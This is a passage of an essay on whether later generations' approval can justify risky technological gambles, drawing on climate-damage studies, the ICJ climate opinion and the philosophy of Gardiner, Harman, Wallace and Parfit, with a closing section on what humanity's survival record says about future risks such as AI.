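*Global emergence of unprecedented lifetime exposure to climate extremes* (Grant, Vanderkelen and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, estimates how unevenly the harm falls on people born in different years. The researchers divided the world's land into squares about 55 kilometres across. For each square, they simulated a climate without industrial emissions and drew 40,000 possible lifetimes from it. They called a person's exposure "unprecedented" if it was higher than in all but one in 10,000 of these lifetimes. They then combined climate projections with population data to count how many people born in each year from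 1960 to 2020 would pass that threshold.

In Brussels the threshold is six severe heatwaves in a lifetime. Someone born there in 1960 can expect three, while someone born there in 2020 can expect about 11 if the world warms by 1.5°C by 2100, 18 if it warms by 2.5°C and 26 if it warms by 3.5°C.

Worldwide, about 16% of people born in 1960 will face unprecedented exposure to heatwaves, whatever happens to emissions now. Among people born in 2020, the share is 52% (62 million people) with 1.5°C of warming and 92% (111 million) with 3.5°C. The study also estimates that, with 3.5°C of warming, 29% of the 2020 group would face unprecedented exposure to crop failures and 14% to river floods.

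Current policies would lead to about 2.7°C of warming. On that path, 95% of the most deprived fifth of children born in 2020 would pass the heat threshold, compared with 78% of the least deprived fifth.

Grant and colleagues' figures are better evidence of who will face extreme heat than of how many people it will hurt, because the study did not model how people adapt. A Belgian with air conditioning, for example, may get through 18 heatwaves more safely than a great-grandparent got through two. But poor people are more likely to face extreme heat and less able to afford protection from it.

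### Tracing the damage to single producers

For a long time, oil companies could answer that nobody could connect their products to any particular loss. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Callahan and Mankin (2025) tried to make that connection in three steps. First, they ran a simple climate model with and without one company's emissions, including those from customers who burned its fuel. They then used the patterns in 80 simulations from larger models to estimate how much those emissions had warmed each region's five hottest days. Finally, they applied a statistical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth, in which growth in tropical regions falls by more than one percentage point in a year when those days are 1°C hotter. They assumed that the economy recovers after two or three years.

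By this method, heat caused by emissions from 111 producers cost the world economy $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12–49 trillion. Chevron's emissions accounted for about $2 trillion of this, although they caused only about 0.025°C of warming.

The losses also depend on when one starts counting. The table gives the losses due to a producer responsible for 5% of the world's emissions.

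| Counting emissions from | Why that year | Heat losses, 1991–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | Start of the emissions record | $4.2 trillion |
| 1977 | Exxon's first successful forecast | $3.3 trillion |
| 1990 | Scientific consensus forming | $2.5 trillion |

Even if a producer pleads ignorance of everything before 1990, the latest starting date, it is still responsible for about 60% of the total.

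The method has a weakness as a way to assign blame, because it removes one company's emissions but leaves the rest of the oil trade unchanged. If Chevron had never existed, other companies would probably have sold much of the same oil, and drivers would have burned it. The estimate is therefore more convincing as a measure of the harm done by the fuel than of the harm done by Chevron's decision to sell it. It also counts only harm from heat, leaving out other harms such as floods and rising seas.

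### What the International Court of Justice advised

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, led a campaign to ask the International Court of Justice what duties governments have to each other on climate. On 23 July 2025, the court unanimously advised that countries have a legal duty to do everything in their power to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they are outside the climate treaties.

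The court found that a country breaks the law if it fails to take appropriate action on emissions, not simply because it emits. It said that producing fossil fuels, licensing exploration and paying subsidies could count as such a failure. A country that breaks the law may have to stop, promise not to repeat the conduct and compensate those it has injured. To win compensation, a claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the unlawful conduct and the damage. The judges thought this link would be harder to show than for local pollution, but not impossible.

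The court was more cautious about future people. It described present generations as trustees who must pass on dignified living conditions, but used that idea only as a guide to interpreting existing law. It also left open when the duties began, so it did not determine whether any country acted unlawfully in, for example, 1995.

The opinion is not binding. In May 2026, 141 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution following up on it, 28 abstained, and eight voted against, including the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia, according to UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026). As of May 2025, no court anywhere had awarded damages for liability in a climate lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

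### Gardiner's argument

Emissions kept rising after governments had accepted the science. People usually explain this by saying that each country wants the others to cut emissions while it carries on as before. Gardiner thinks this explanation is too hopeful. Countries with a shared problem can bargain, since all of them suffer if they fail, and they can punish any country that cheats, but people who live at different times can't bargain with or punish each other.

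He makes the point with a simplified model in which generations do not overlap. Every generation except the first would prefer that all of them limited their pollution, because each inherits the pollution of those before it. The first inherits none, so it would only lose by limiting its own. Once a later generation has power, it also gains by polluting, whatever the others do, because it cannot change what its predecessors did and its successors cannot reward or punish it. Each generation therefore has a reason to pass the harm on to the next, and the harm grows over time.

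In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner warns of a "tyranny of the contemporary", in which a generation serves itself at the expense of later ones. The danger is greatest with what he calls front-loaded goods, such as cheap energy from coal, which benefit the people who produce them and leave most of the harm to later generations. He adds that a generation in this position will be tempted to deceive itself, for instance by dwelling on scientific uncertainty or celebrating weak agreements. The harm may also compound. If people in 2150 are desperate, they may be justified in burning more fuel to survive, even though this harms people in 2250.

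Gardiner accepts that real generations overlap and that most parents care what happens to their children. He suspects that people care about the future more than their institutions allow them to show, because elections come every few years and future buyers have no say in today's markets. His model is therefore best read as describing incentives, which people can resist.

People do sometimes pay to help later generations. From 2000, German households paid high electricity prices to support solar power when it was still very expensive. The subsidies created a large market, Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply it, and the price of panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Later generations everywhere will benefit from that spending. Expected warming under current policies has also fallen, from roughly 3.5°C at the time of the 2015 Paris Agreement to about 2.7°C. Gardiner replies that solutions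 that pay for themselves depend on luck, because they work only as long as clean energy is also the cheaper choice.

Gardiner remains pessimistic. In *We Never Had Paris* (2026), he asks whether the Paris Agreement was greenwashing on a planetary scale, and in *Paris in a Stormy Climate* he notes that his commentators were generally sympathetic. But expected warming has dropped by almost a degree, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the past decade produced only empty promises.

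### Don't later people also inherit the wealth?

An optimist can reply that these are only the losses. People born today inherit a warmer climate, but also the hospitals, roads and knowledge that fossil-fuelled economies paid for. So far the figures support the optimist's view. Callahan and Mankin's $28 trillion in losses is between 1% and 2% of everything the world produced in those thirty years, and industrialization raised incomes many times over.

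Wealth also protects people from the weather. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2020 Cyclone Amphan killed a few dozen there, largely because the country now has good forecasts and thousands of shelters.

The future may follow the same pattern. Suppose that average income grows by 1.5% a year for 75 years, and that climate change then takes away a fifth of it. Compared with today, the average person would have

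1.015⁷⁵ × 0.8 ≈ 2.4 times as much.

Many people would reasonably choose that world over a cooler one that had never industrialized. The calculation assumes that growth continues. Severe enough climate change could prevent that, but the assumption isn't foolish.

But we cannot tell from an average whether the people who lose are the ones who gained. In Callahan and Mankin's results, heat from the five largest producers lowered annual income per person by more than 1% across South America, Africa and Southeast Asia. The losses were smaller in the United States and Europe, where four of those five companies have their headquarters.

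Under a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change counts as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. Fossil fuels may well pass, but the test doesn't require anyone to pay the compensation. Governments set up a fund for climate loss and damage in 2022, and by 2025 they had pledged less than $1 billion to it.

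Gains can cancel losses when the same person receives both, or when the winners actually pay. Someone in Bangladesh who survived a cyclone in a concrete shelter has received part of the benefit, and it is fair to count it. A labourer who dies of heat in a village without electricity has not, and the wealth of Houston does nothing for him. Callahan and Mankin compare the producers to a drug company that fails to warn patients about side effects. The company remains liable even if the medicine does a great deal of good, and its customers have already paid it for the benefits. (The non-identity problem complicates any claim that a particular later person is worse off.)

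The optimist's reply also depends on comparing a world with fossil fuels to a world without them. But steam engines and power stations already existed by 1990, so a government then was choosing only how much more fuel to burn.

Some countries burned less fossil fuel and still grew. Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991, and by 2017 its emissions were about a quarter lower than in 1990, while its economy was more than three-quarters larger. Sweden had plenty of hydroelectric and nuclear power, so not every country could have copied it. But France had also built a mostly nuclear electricity system in about fifteen years without becoming poor. The IPCC estimates that limiting warming to 2°C would leave the world economy 1.3–2.7% smaller in 2050 than under current policies, before counting the damage avoided. That would delay economic growth by about a year.

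China is a much better case for the optimist. Its coal use more than tripled between 1990 and 2013, while hundreds of millions of its people escaped extreme poverty. Solar power was then far too expensive to replace the coal, and a strict limit on emissions would have kept many of those people poor for longer. There is therefore a good defence of the later emissions that came from bringing electricity and factories to poor countries. The defence is weak for rich countries, which could have used energy more efficiently, kept their nuclear reactors open and spent much more on developing alternatives.

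Inherited wealth may even add to what living people owe. The philosopher Axel Gosseries argues that emissions from before 1990 do not matter morally to present climate duties. Duus-Otterstrom (2024), in *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, disagrees, drawing on the idea that present people may have special duties to combat climate change. If someone's inherited comfort comes partly from a process that is flooding other people's homes, the size of that inheritance is a reason for them to help.

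### Two harms that governments largely stopped

Industrial societies have stopped other slow and invisible harms, such as those from leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped to develop both.

In 1921 Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered that a lead compound made engines run smoothly. Within three years, workers at the plants that made it were dying of lead poisoning. Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease, warned in 1925 that the exhaust would endanger the public, but the government allowed sales to continue. For the next forty years, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on the compound's safety.

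The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. New cars needed catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead damages the converters, so carmakers now had a reason to want it gone. Average blood lead in Americans fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. In 2021, a century after Midgley's discovery, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

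The ozone treaty came much faster. In 1928 Midgley helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which made refrigerators safer by replacing poisonous and flammable gases. Nobody then had reason to suspect that CFCs were harmful. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and break down ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which has since phased out about 99% of ozone-destroying chemicals. The ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

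Leaded petrol and CFCs were easier to phase out than fossil fuels, mainly because people could keep the benefit without the harm. Cars run well on unleaded petrol, and refrigerators work with other gases. A small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support a phase-out once it expected to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also limited trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer members pay for the change. But fossil fuels powered almost the entire economy, and for most of the past century nothing could replace them at a similar price.

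The people who paid also had much to gain. Parents who supported unleaded petrol were protecting their own children, whose blood lead fell within a few years. In the 1980s, the American government calculated that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancers to be worthwhile even if no other country joined in. Neither success refutes Gardiner, because in both cases a generation acted largely in its own interest. Cheap solar and wind power may now be giving people a similar interest in limiting climate change, about thirty years late.

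### The six questions

Millions of people chose to burn fuel, as in the rest of industrialization, but governments made the important decisions of recent decades. They licensed the mines and wells, subsidized the fuel and decided whether to limit emissions. The people who will live with the results longest had no vote, and many poor countries had little influence.

Whether emitters knew about the harm depends on when they lived. Arrhenius and Callendar gave people in their day no good reason to stop burning coal. But governments had a warning after 1965, and after 1990 they had an official assessment they had requested. About half of all the carbon dioxide was emitted after 1990, so a modern energy minister can't plead ignorance as a Victorian mill owner could.

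With fossil fuels, the people who benefit and the people who are harmed overlap less than in the other cases. Boylston's patients took a risk for their own protection, and users of nuclear electricity lived near the reactors. But a person born in a rich country in 1960 has had a lifetime of cheap energy and will probably die before the worst of the warming, while a child born in Niger in 2020 will have used very little of that energy and will face much more of the heat.

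The harm has been slow to appear. People had burned coal on a large scale for about two centuries before scientists could clearly distinguish human-caused warming from natural variation. Until then, a survey of descendants would have found almost nobody who complained about carbon dioxide. Even now such a survey would be premature, because most of the people who will live with the warming have not been born.

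Reversing the damage would be extremely expensive. By the IPCC's figure, cooling the planet by 0.45°C would mean removing about a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. At $100 a tonne, that would cost $100 trillion, nearly the world's annual economic output, and today's machines cost several times more per tonne. Cooling the air also would not bring back extinct species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet.

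## Does it justify a gamble that descendants are glad of it?

Most people today approve of vaccination, and few would undo industrialization. Even if their approval were unanimous and well informed, the endorsement argument would still have to show why it means their ancestors acted rightly. Philosophers have tested this inference mainly on smaller decisions, such as whether to have a child, where it is easier to see what the later gladness depends on.

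### Harman on being glad later

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She knew that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should. People reason the same way about much larger choices, such as which of two jobs to take. Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, rather than feeling happy. Being glad in this sense is close to endorsing a past gamble.

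This reasoning appears to rest on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer an outcome now if they reasonably believe that they will later prefer it, that this later preference will be reasonable, and that they will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs. If a doctor knows that tomorrow's test results will give her good reason to be 90% confident of a diagnosis, she should be 90% confident today, because her future self will be better informed. The endorsement argument applies this idea across generations. Descendants know how the gamble turned out, so it seems their preference should override their ancestors' doubts.

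Harman thinks Reflection for Desires is false. One of her counterexamples is a fourteen-year-old girl who is deciding whether to have a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and prefer having had it, and both the love and the preference will be reasonable. She may even admit years later that things would have gone much better if she had waited and had a different child. But before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, and she should prefer to wait.

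Harman also describes a couple whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. They can give him a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech. If they don't, he will probably grow up happy, with friendships, interests and a character that his deafness helped to form. His parents will love the man he has become and will not wish for a very different one in his place. Harman still thinks they should choose the implant, because she believes the losses from deafness outweigh the benefits. Many deaf people reject that judgement, but her case against the principle depends only on the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer leaving him deaf.

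In both examples, the later preference comes from attachment to a particular person, and that attachment depends on the choice. A well-informed later belief is a good guide to what to believe when deciding, because the truth does not change between the decision and the moment of looking back, but what it is reasonable to prefer can change when there is someone new to love.

The reasoning also leads to a contradiction. If the girl waits and has a son in her twenties, she will love him and be glad that she waited. She will be glad whichever she does, so by the same reasoning she should both have a baby now and wait. Harman rejects the reply that either choice is therefore fine, because an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that her life will go much better if she waits.

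Asking which choice would leave a person more strongly glad does not help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. Yet Mary would love a fifth child intensely, and would feel only a mild satisfaction at having been prudent if she did not have one.

If the world had never industrialized, people would still have loved their own children and villages, and few would have wished that strangers had lived instead. Almost any history that leaves people with lives worth living will also leave them glad to exist, so their gladness is weak evidence that their history was a good one.

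Harman thinks later gladness is usually a good sign that a choice was the best one, because people are usually glad of a choice for the same reason that made it best. For example, she would be glad of an evening spent working on a paper because the paper would be better for it. The sign is unreliable if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from love for someone or an inability to identify with the person one might have been.

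It therefore matters why descendants are glad. A woman may be glad of industrialization because her children survived infancy, a benefit any parent in 1760 would also have recognized. Or she may be glad because her children would never have been conceived without it, in which case she is expressing her attachment to them. Optimists can fairly cite the low death rate among children in support of the gamble, but her gladness adds little to that argument.

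Harman also examines an argument some deaf advocates use that closely resembles the optimist's. A deaf adult is glad that nobody cured her as a baby. Her preference is reasonable and her case is not special, so she concludes that nobody should cure deaf babies. Harman answers that her preference is reasonable only because deafness has already shaped her life, which is not yet true of a baby. An optimist who is glad of past gambles and sees nothing special about them makes the same mistake in concluding that people should take the next one. People have grown attached to the industrial world, but nobody is yet attached to a world that advanced AI would create.

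### Choosing for other people

Most of Harman's examples concern people who choose for themselves, or parents who consult their own future feelings, but a technological gamble is largely a choice on behalf of others. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) asks whether a parent can justify a decision by predicting that the child will be glad of it. Parents who insist on piano lessons often defend them this way, and the defence can be fair.

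Howard then retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini circus family. The clown said on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. The father could probably have predicted his son's gratitude, but he still had no right to break the boy's legs.

Howard sees two faults in the father's reasoning. First, breaking the boy's legs closed off most other ways of life, so the boy's gratitude might only be a way of coping with what was left, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Second, the father considered his son's attitude to only one course of action. If he had left the boy's legs alone, his son would have been glad of that too, and nobody would have had reason to think he was only coping.

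She proposes a stricter test, in which predicted gladness helps to justify a decision if the other person would be glad of it and would also have regretted the alternative. Inoculation comes close to passing. A man whose parents had him inoculated could be glad of the protection, and a man who caught smallpox because his parents refused could reasonably wish they had agreed. It is less clear whether industrialization passes. If England had not industrialized, its people would have had plenty to regret, such as children dying of diseases that a richer country could prevent, but they would have had no reason to regret existing instead of the people alive today.

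Howard also distinguishes being pleased with a result from approving of the decision. A child whose father quadruples the college fund on slot machines may enjoy the money without thinking the bet was justified. Someone who says they are glad of industrialization may likewise mean only that they enjoy its benefits.

### Wallace on affirming the past

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace has drawn more troubling conclusions from attachment. His *Précis of The View from Here* (2016) summarizes his book on how people look back on things they can no longer change. He defines full regret as including a preference that the past had been different. Affirmation is the opposite preference, so nobody can consistently hold both towards the same event.

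Wallace derives from this what he calls the affirmation dynamic. A mother who affirms her child's existence must also affirm whatever that existence required. If she conceived the child at fourteen, she can't wish that she had waited. The child may also owe its existence to two distant ancestors who met in a refugee camp during a pointless war. Loving one person can therefore commit people to affirming terrible events, often without their knowing it. Wallace calls this conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

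He finds a similar problem, which he calls the bourgeois predicament, in comfortable lives. People who devote themselves to expensive pursuits, such as research at a great university, depend on wealth that grew out of injustice. Industrial Britain's wealth fits his description, since some of it came from cotton that enslaved people grew.

Wallace insists that affirming a decision does not justify it. The young mother's decision was wrong when she made it, and her later inability to regret it does not make it right. If affirming something justified it, love for the refugees' descendant would justify the war. An optimist might welcome the suggestion that nobody can consistently love the modern world and regret the gambles behind it, but on Wallace's view this would not justify those gambles.

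Wallace also discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's fictional version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his wife and children, goes to the South Seas and becomes a great artist. Because he succeeded, he can't simply wish he had stayed at home. But Wallace thinks Gauguin should feel deeply ambivalent, because his family's complaint against him is as strong as ever. The young mother's case is different because the person with the main complaint against her is her daughter, who is glad to be alive.

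The costs of industrialization look much more like the harm to Gauguin's family. The enslaved people who grew the cotton and the children who died of coal smoke did not enjoy the later benefits. They still have a complaint even if other people are glad of the results, just as Gauguin's wife still has a complaint against him even if museum visitors enjoy his paintings.

Thomas Nagel, who reviewed Wallace's book for the London Review of Books in 2014, thinks the affirmation dynamic reaches too far back. He asks whether a person who would never have been conceived without Hitler's rise to power must affirm the Holocaust, and answers that affirmation has something like a statute of limitations. People can take much of the world they did not create as given, and limit their affirmation and regret to what came afterwards. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that Wallace offers surprisingly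 little defence of the affirmation dynamic, and questions whether his theory leaves room for the ambivalence he ascribes to Gauguin.

Nagel's reply fits how most people feel about the distant past, but it does not support the endorsement argument. If living people can treat the steam engine as part of the world they were born into, they can be glad of a good life without judging the people who built the engine.

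### Parfit and the people who would not have existed

Derek Parfit explained why large policies, like a girl's decision to have a child, affect who will exist. In one case from his *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), the Nuclear Technician, a lazy man fails to check a tank of buried waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. Here, however, the same people would have been born whether or not he checked, so he has made them worse off. It is no excuse that they did not exist when he made his choice, just as a man who leaves a trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later.

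In the Risky Policy, a community chooses an energy source that gives it a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries but carries risks after that. A similar catastrophe follows, but this time the choice has also changed who was born. It altered the details of people's lives, and so whom they married and when they conceived. A child conceived in a different month would have come from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been someone else. Parfit points out that the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early, must have affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He asks how many people could truly say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

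After two centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. The victims of the catastrophe have lives that are worth living on the whole and would otherwise never have existed, so the Risky Policy is not worse for any of them. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit (1984) sets out at greater length in the chapter of that name in *Reasons and Persons*.

Descendants who owe their lives to a gamble seem to have no grounds for complaint, and perhaps some for gratitude, but this would be so even if the gamble had ended in disaster. Their gratitude therefore doesn't show whether the gamble was a good one. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, imagines a country that builds nuclear weapons instead of a larger army. Deterrence keeps the peace for eight generations, and then a war kills two-thirds of the population and leaves a brutal, polluted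 world. Everyone born afterwards owes their existence to the bomb. If they find their lives worth living, perhaps they should thank the people who built it.

Parfit denied that a choice can be wrong only if it is worse for someone. He was inclined to think the objection to the Risky Policy just as strong as the objection to the technician's laziness. To test this intuition, he imagined two medical programmes, with money for only one:

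- Doctors test pregnant women and treat a condition that would otherwise give the child a disability.
- Doctors test women before they conceive and advise those with a temporary condition, which would cause the same disability, to wait two months.

Testing during pregnancy and testing before conception would each mean 1,000 more healthy births a year and 1,000 fewer with the disability. If the government cancels the tests during pregnancy, 1,000 disabled people a year can say that they would otherwise have been healthy. If it cancels the tests before conception, nobody can say this, because the healthy children would have been different people. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile.

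Not everyone shares his judgement. Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) describes a common middle position, on which people have some reason to avoid bad effects on future people even when nobody ends up worse off, but a weaker reason than usual. McMahan's *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* (2021) concludes that the reason not to cause a climate catastrophe a century from now is somewhat weaker than many people have assumed. David Boonin goes furthest, holding that a choice cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. He concedes that this is hard to believe of a policy that would kill tens of thousands of people for a slightly higher standard of living.

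An optimist could use Boonin's view to excuse a past gamble, but would then have to give up the claim that distant descendants gained from it. If a disastrous policy does not make its distant victims worse off, then a successful one does not make its distant heirs better off, since they would otherwise not have existed. The optimist could reply that existence is itself a benefit, but in that case Rendall's survivors gained from the bomb.

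McMahan once suggested that people who are glad to have been conceived might thereby waive, after the fact, any right that their parents violated. Rendall responds by imagining a housing shortage in which 1,000 people want ten flats. If the law lets tenants waive their right to a decent home, landlords will choose those who accept the worst conditions. The ten who get flats are glad, since landlords might otherwise have chosen someone else. Yet tenants as a group live in worse housing, and landlords take more than their share.

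In the same way, each person born after a reckless gamble may be glad of it, although future people as a group get less than they should. The comparison is imperfect because the disappointed applicants are real, unlike people who never exist. Rendall replies that ticket touts treat buyers unfairly even if those buyers are delighted to get in.

### Does a policy decide who exists?

Tremmel (2018) argues in *Fact-insensitive thought experiments in climate ethics* that the non-identity problem should not worry climate policymakers. Countless things affect who meets whom, from the opening hours of bars to dating apps. A high-emissions policy is like one of many stones thrown into a pond at once. As the number of causes grows, the influence of each shrinks towards zero, so he thinks it misleading to say that the policy caused anyone to exist.

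He illustrates this with a father who drives to work. When his daughter reproaches him for the pollution, he answers that if he had cycled, he would have come home at a different time and she would never have been born. She replies that the same is true of traffic jams, the cat he stopped to pet and a billion other things, and that none of this excuses the pollution.

The daughter has the better of the argument, but her answer does not refute Parfit. He needs only the claim that under another policy different people would have lived, and Tremmel's own arithmetic supports it. Suppose that a policy changes the family lives of a quarter of a population of 80 million, and that a child counts as unaffected only if both parents are. Since three-quarters of people are unaffected at the start, the share after n generations is

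0.75^(2^n).

That is 56% after one generation, 32% after two, 10% after three and 1% after four. After about 180 years, only one unaffected person is left.

Tremmel's objection works better against gratitude. When people choose between policies, any particular possible person is very unlikely ever to exist, whichever policy they pick. Tremmel reports that the philosopher Melinda Roberts, for related reasons, thinks cases like the Risky Policy involve a fallacy about probability. The railway builders could not have intended or predicted the existence of anyone now alive. People alive today have no more reason to thank the builders for their own existence than to thank whoever set the opening hours of the pub where their great-grandparents met.

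### Reckless choices that turn out well

People who gain from a choice may still have grounds to condemn it. Parfit imagines a drunk driver who causes a crash in which another man loses a leg. A year later war breaks out. If the man had kept his leg, he would have gone to the front and died, so the crash saved his life. The driver is still to blame, because he knew he might injure someone and could not have known about the war.

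Wallace has a similar example. A man breaks his promise to drive a friend to the airport, and the friend misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board. The friend can't regret the broken promise, but the man should still have kept it.

Williams gave luck a larger role. His Gauguin cannot know when he leaves home whether he has the talent to succeed, and in Williams's view only success can justify his choice. If he fails, he will have nothing but self-reproach. Philosophers call it moral luck when how we judge a person depends on something outside that person's control. But Williams thought that success justified the choice only to Gauguin himself, and that his family would still have a bitter complaint. That is not enough for the endorsement argument, which is supposed to justify a gamble to everyone it affected.

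Judging choices by what people could foresee can also count in a gambler's favour. An adult who chose inoculation during the Boston epidemic and died of it still made a reasonable choice, because the odds were good. By the same standard, a rich country that burned more coal after 1990, when its government knew the science, would have acted badly even if an unexpected invention had later removed the carbon dioxide cheaply.

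### The people nobody can ask

Barnett's comparison of AI with the arrival of farming raises a different problem. He accepts that war, slavery and population replacement wiped out whole hunter-gatherer cultures, but points out that the human species survived.

Some hunter-gatherers did make the trade that he is glad his ancestors made, by taking up farming or having children with farmers. Others left very few descendants. In 2019, Selina Brace and colleagues reported from ancient DNA that the farmers who reached Britain around 4000 BC largely replaced the people already living there. British settlers arrived in Tasmania in 1803 and took over Aboriginal hunting grounds for sheep. The Aboriginal population had once numbered several thousand, but by 1847 fewer than fifty people remained in the government's Aboriginal settlement. The island's Aboriginal community today descends from a small number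 of survivors.

Barnett's talk of a trade fits only people who had a choice, which may include those who planted crops but does not include those whose land the farmers took.

Surveying descendants can't correct for these losses. Suppose a technology reaches 1,000 people. In the wars that follow, 700 of them die without children, while the other 300 prosper and eventually have 30,000 descendants. If every descendant is glad, a survey will show unanimous approval of something that killed most of the people who first faced it. The result would be the same if 900 had died and the survivors' descendants were all glad.

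*pausing ai is progress*, a reply to opponents of a pause, uses the example of the Neanderthals, whom modern humans outcompeted in Ice Age Europe. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA, so the Neanderthals have living descendants of a sort. Many of these descendants are presumably glad to be alive, but it would be strange to conclude from this that things went well for the Neanderthals.

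Even the early farmers may not have benefited from farming. In his 1987 essay against agriculture, Jared Diamond cited skeletons from Greece and Turkey, where the average height of men fell from about 5 feet 9 inches at the end of the Ice Age to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. Height is an imperfect guide, partly because the later skeletons may come from a different population. Farming also fed many more people. But it began about 12,000 years ago, and most of the gains in health and income came in the last two centuries. At thirty years to a generation, nearly 400 generations lived before farming began to look as good a gamble as it does now.

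### The optimist's best repair

An optimist can keep the most persuasive part of the argument without relying on descendants' gladness. In his work on the non-identity problem, Parfit explained what is wrong with the Risky Policy by proposing that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the people who might have lived instead. By the same reasoning, it is better if they have a higher one. The optimist can then say that industrialization was good because people now live longer, are richer and lose far fewer children than the people who would otherwise have lived, even though these are different people.

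Barnett avoids the non-identity problem more directly by defending faster AI development for its benefits to people already alive, who exist whichever policy governments choose. He says that outside debates about AI, people rarely ask why a decision should rest on near-term effects rather than on the next billion years. That is a reasonable defence of his focus, but the same living people would also bear the risks, so the calculation has to include both benefits and risks.

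Comparing lives makes a much better argument than appealing to gladness, but it is harder to prove. It depends on choosing the right alternative. Parfit contrasts the girl of fourteen with another girl of the same age who will soon become sterile and must have a child now or never. Their children get the same poor start, but only the girl who could have waited can be criticized, because she could have given a later child a better one. Industrialization looks excellent beside a country of poor farm labourers, but the optimist must also compare it with an industrial Britain that protected child workers earlier and did not buy cotton from slaveholders.

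The comparison must include results that might have happened but did not. Suppose that life without some technology is worth 8 units to each person. Introducing it quickly has a 90% chance of raising this to 12 and a 10% chance of lowering it to 2. Introducing it carefully raises it to 11.5 for certain. The quick introduction has an expected value of

(0.9 × 12) + (0.1 × 2) = 11 units per person,

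so the careful one is better. Yet nine times out of ten, people who look back on the quick introduction will correctly say that they are better off than they would have been with more caution.

Population size is a harder problem, because Parfit's principle covers only cases in which the same number of people live either way, and industrialization changed that number too. If the choice is between 6 million people whose lives are worth 10 units each and 21 million whose lives are worth 8, the totals are 60 million and 168 million units. Someone who judges by total wellbeing will prefer the larger population, while someone who judges by the average will prefer the smaller.

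Parfit thought average wellbeing was a poor guide to which population is better. But judging by total wellbeing leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In his last essay, unfinished when he died, he argued for a principle that he thought would help avoid this conclusion. The difficulty matters less for industrialization as a whole, since both the number of people and their average standard of living have risen enormously since 1760.

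Even a large overall gain may not justify what happened to the people who lost. Rendall thinks that people are owed a decent minimum and a fair share, and that the present generation must avoid even a small risk of permanent disaster because so many people may live in the future. An optimist who compares lives has to explain why benefits to some people can justify death or slavery for others, or show that the same gains were possible without those harms. Inoculation comes closest to meeting this demand, because most people who faced its risks would have been in greater danger without it.

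## How much does a good record tell us about the next gamble?

People have feared many technologies that turned out well. In 1974 leading biologists halted some of their own experiments moving genes between organisms because they feared creating new diseases. They agreed on safety rules the next year, and microbes carrying a human gene now make most of the world's insulin. In the 1970s, prominent critics warned that "test-tube babies" might suffer terrible abnormalities. Parents have since used the method to conceive more than ten million children, most of them healthy.

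An optimist can argue from this record and still admit that technology does harm. Coal smoke and CFCs did great damage, but people noticed and in time put much of it right. No invention has ended civilization, and everyone who predicted that one soon would has so far been wrong. Anyone who expects the next technology to be different therefore needs to explain why.

### The survival calculation

Suppose that humanity has adopted fifty major technologies, and that each carried the same independent chance r of causing extinction. The chance of surviving all fifty is

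(1 − r)^50.

The chance of survival is 60.5% if r is 1% but only 7.7% if r is 5%, so survival is about eight times as likely at the lower value of r. Someone who began by thinking the two values equally plausible should now be about 89% confident that r is 1%.

The same formula also shows that the record is weak evidence about small risks. If each technology carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of surviving fifty is 95.1%, only 1.6 times the chance if each carries a 1% risk. Yet a 1% risk adds up when repeated. Fifty more technologies at that level would have a 39.5% chance of killing everyone. So even taken at face value, a clean record is good evidence against very high risks but poor evidence that the risk is low enough to accept.

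### If only survivors can look

Observer selection complicates this, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if one of the fifty technologies had caused extinction. Some researchers therefore conclude that survival is much weaker evidence than it seems. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave this idea its name, which refers to the part of possible history that no one could live to observe.

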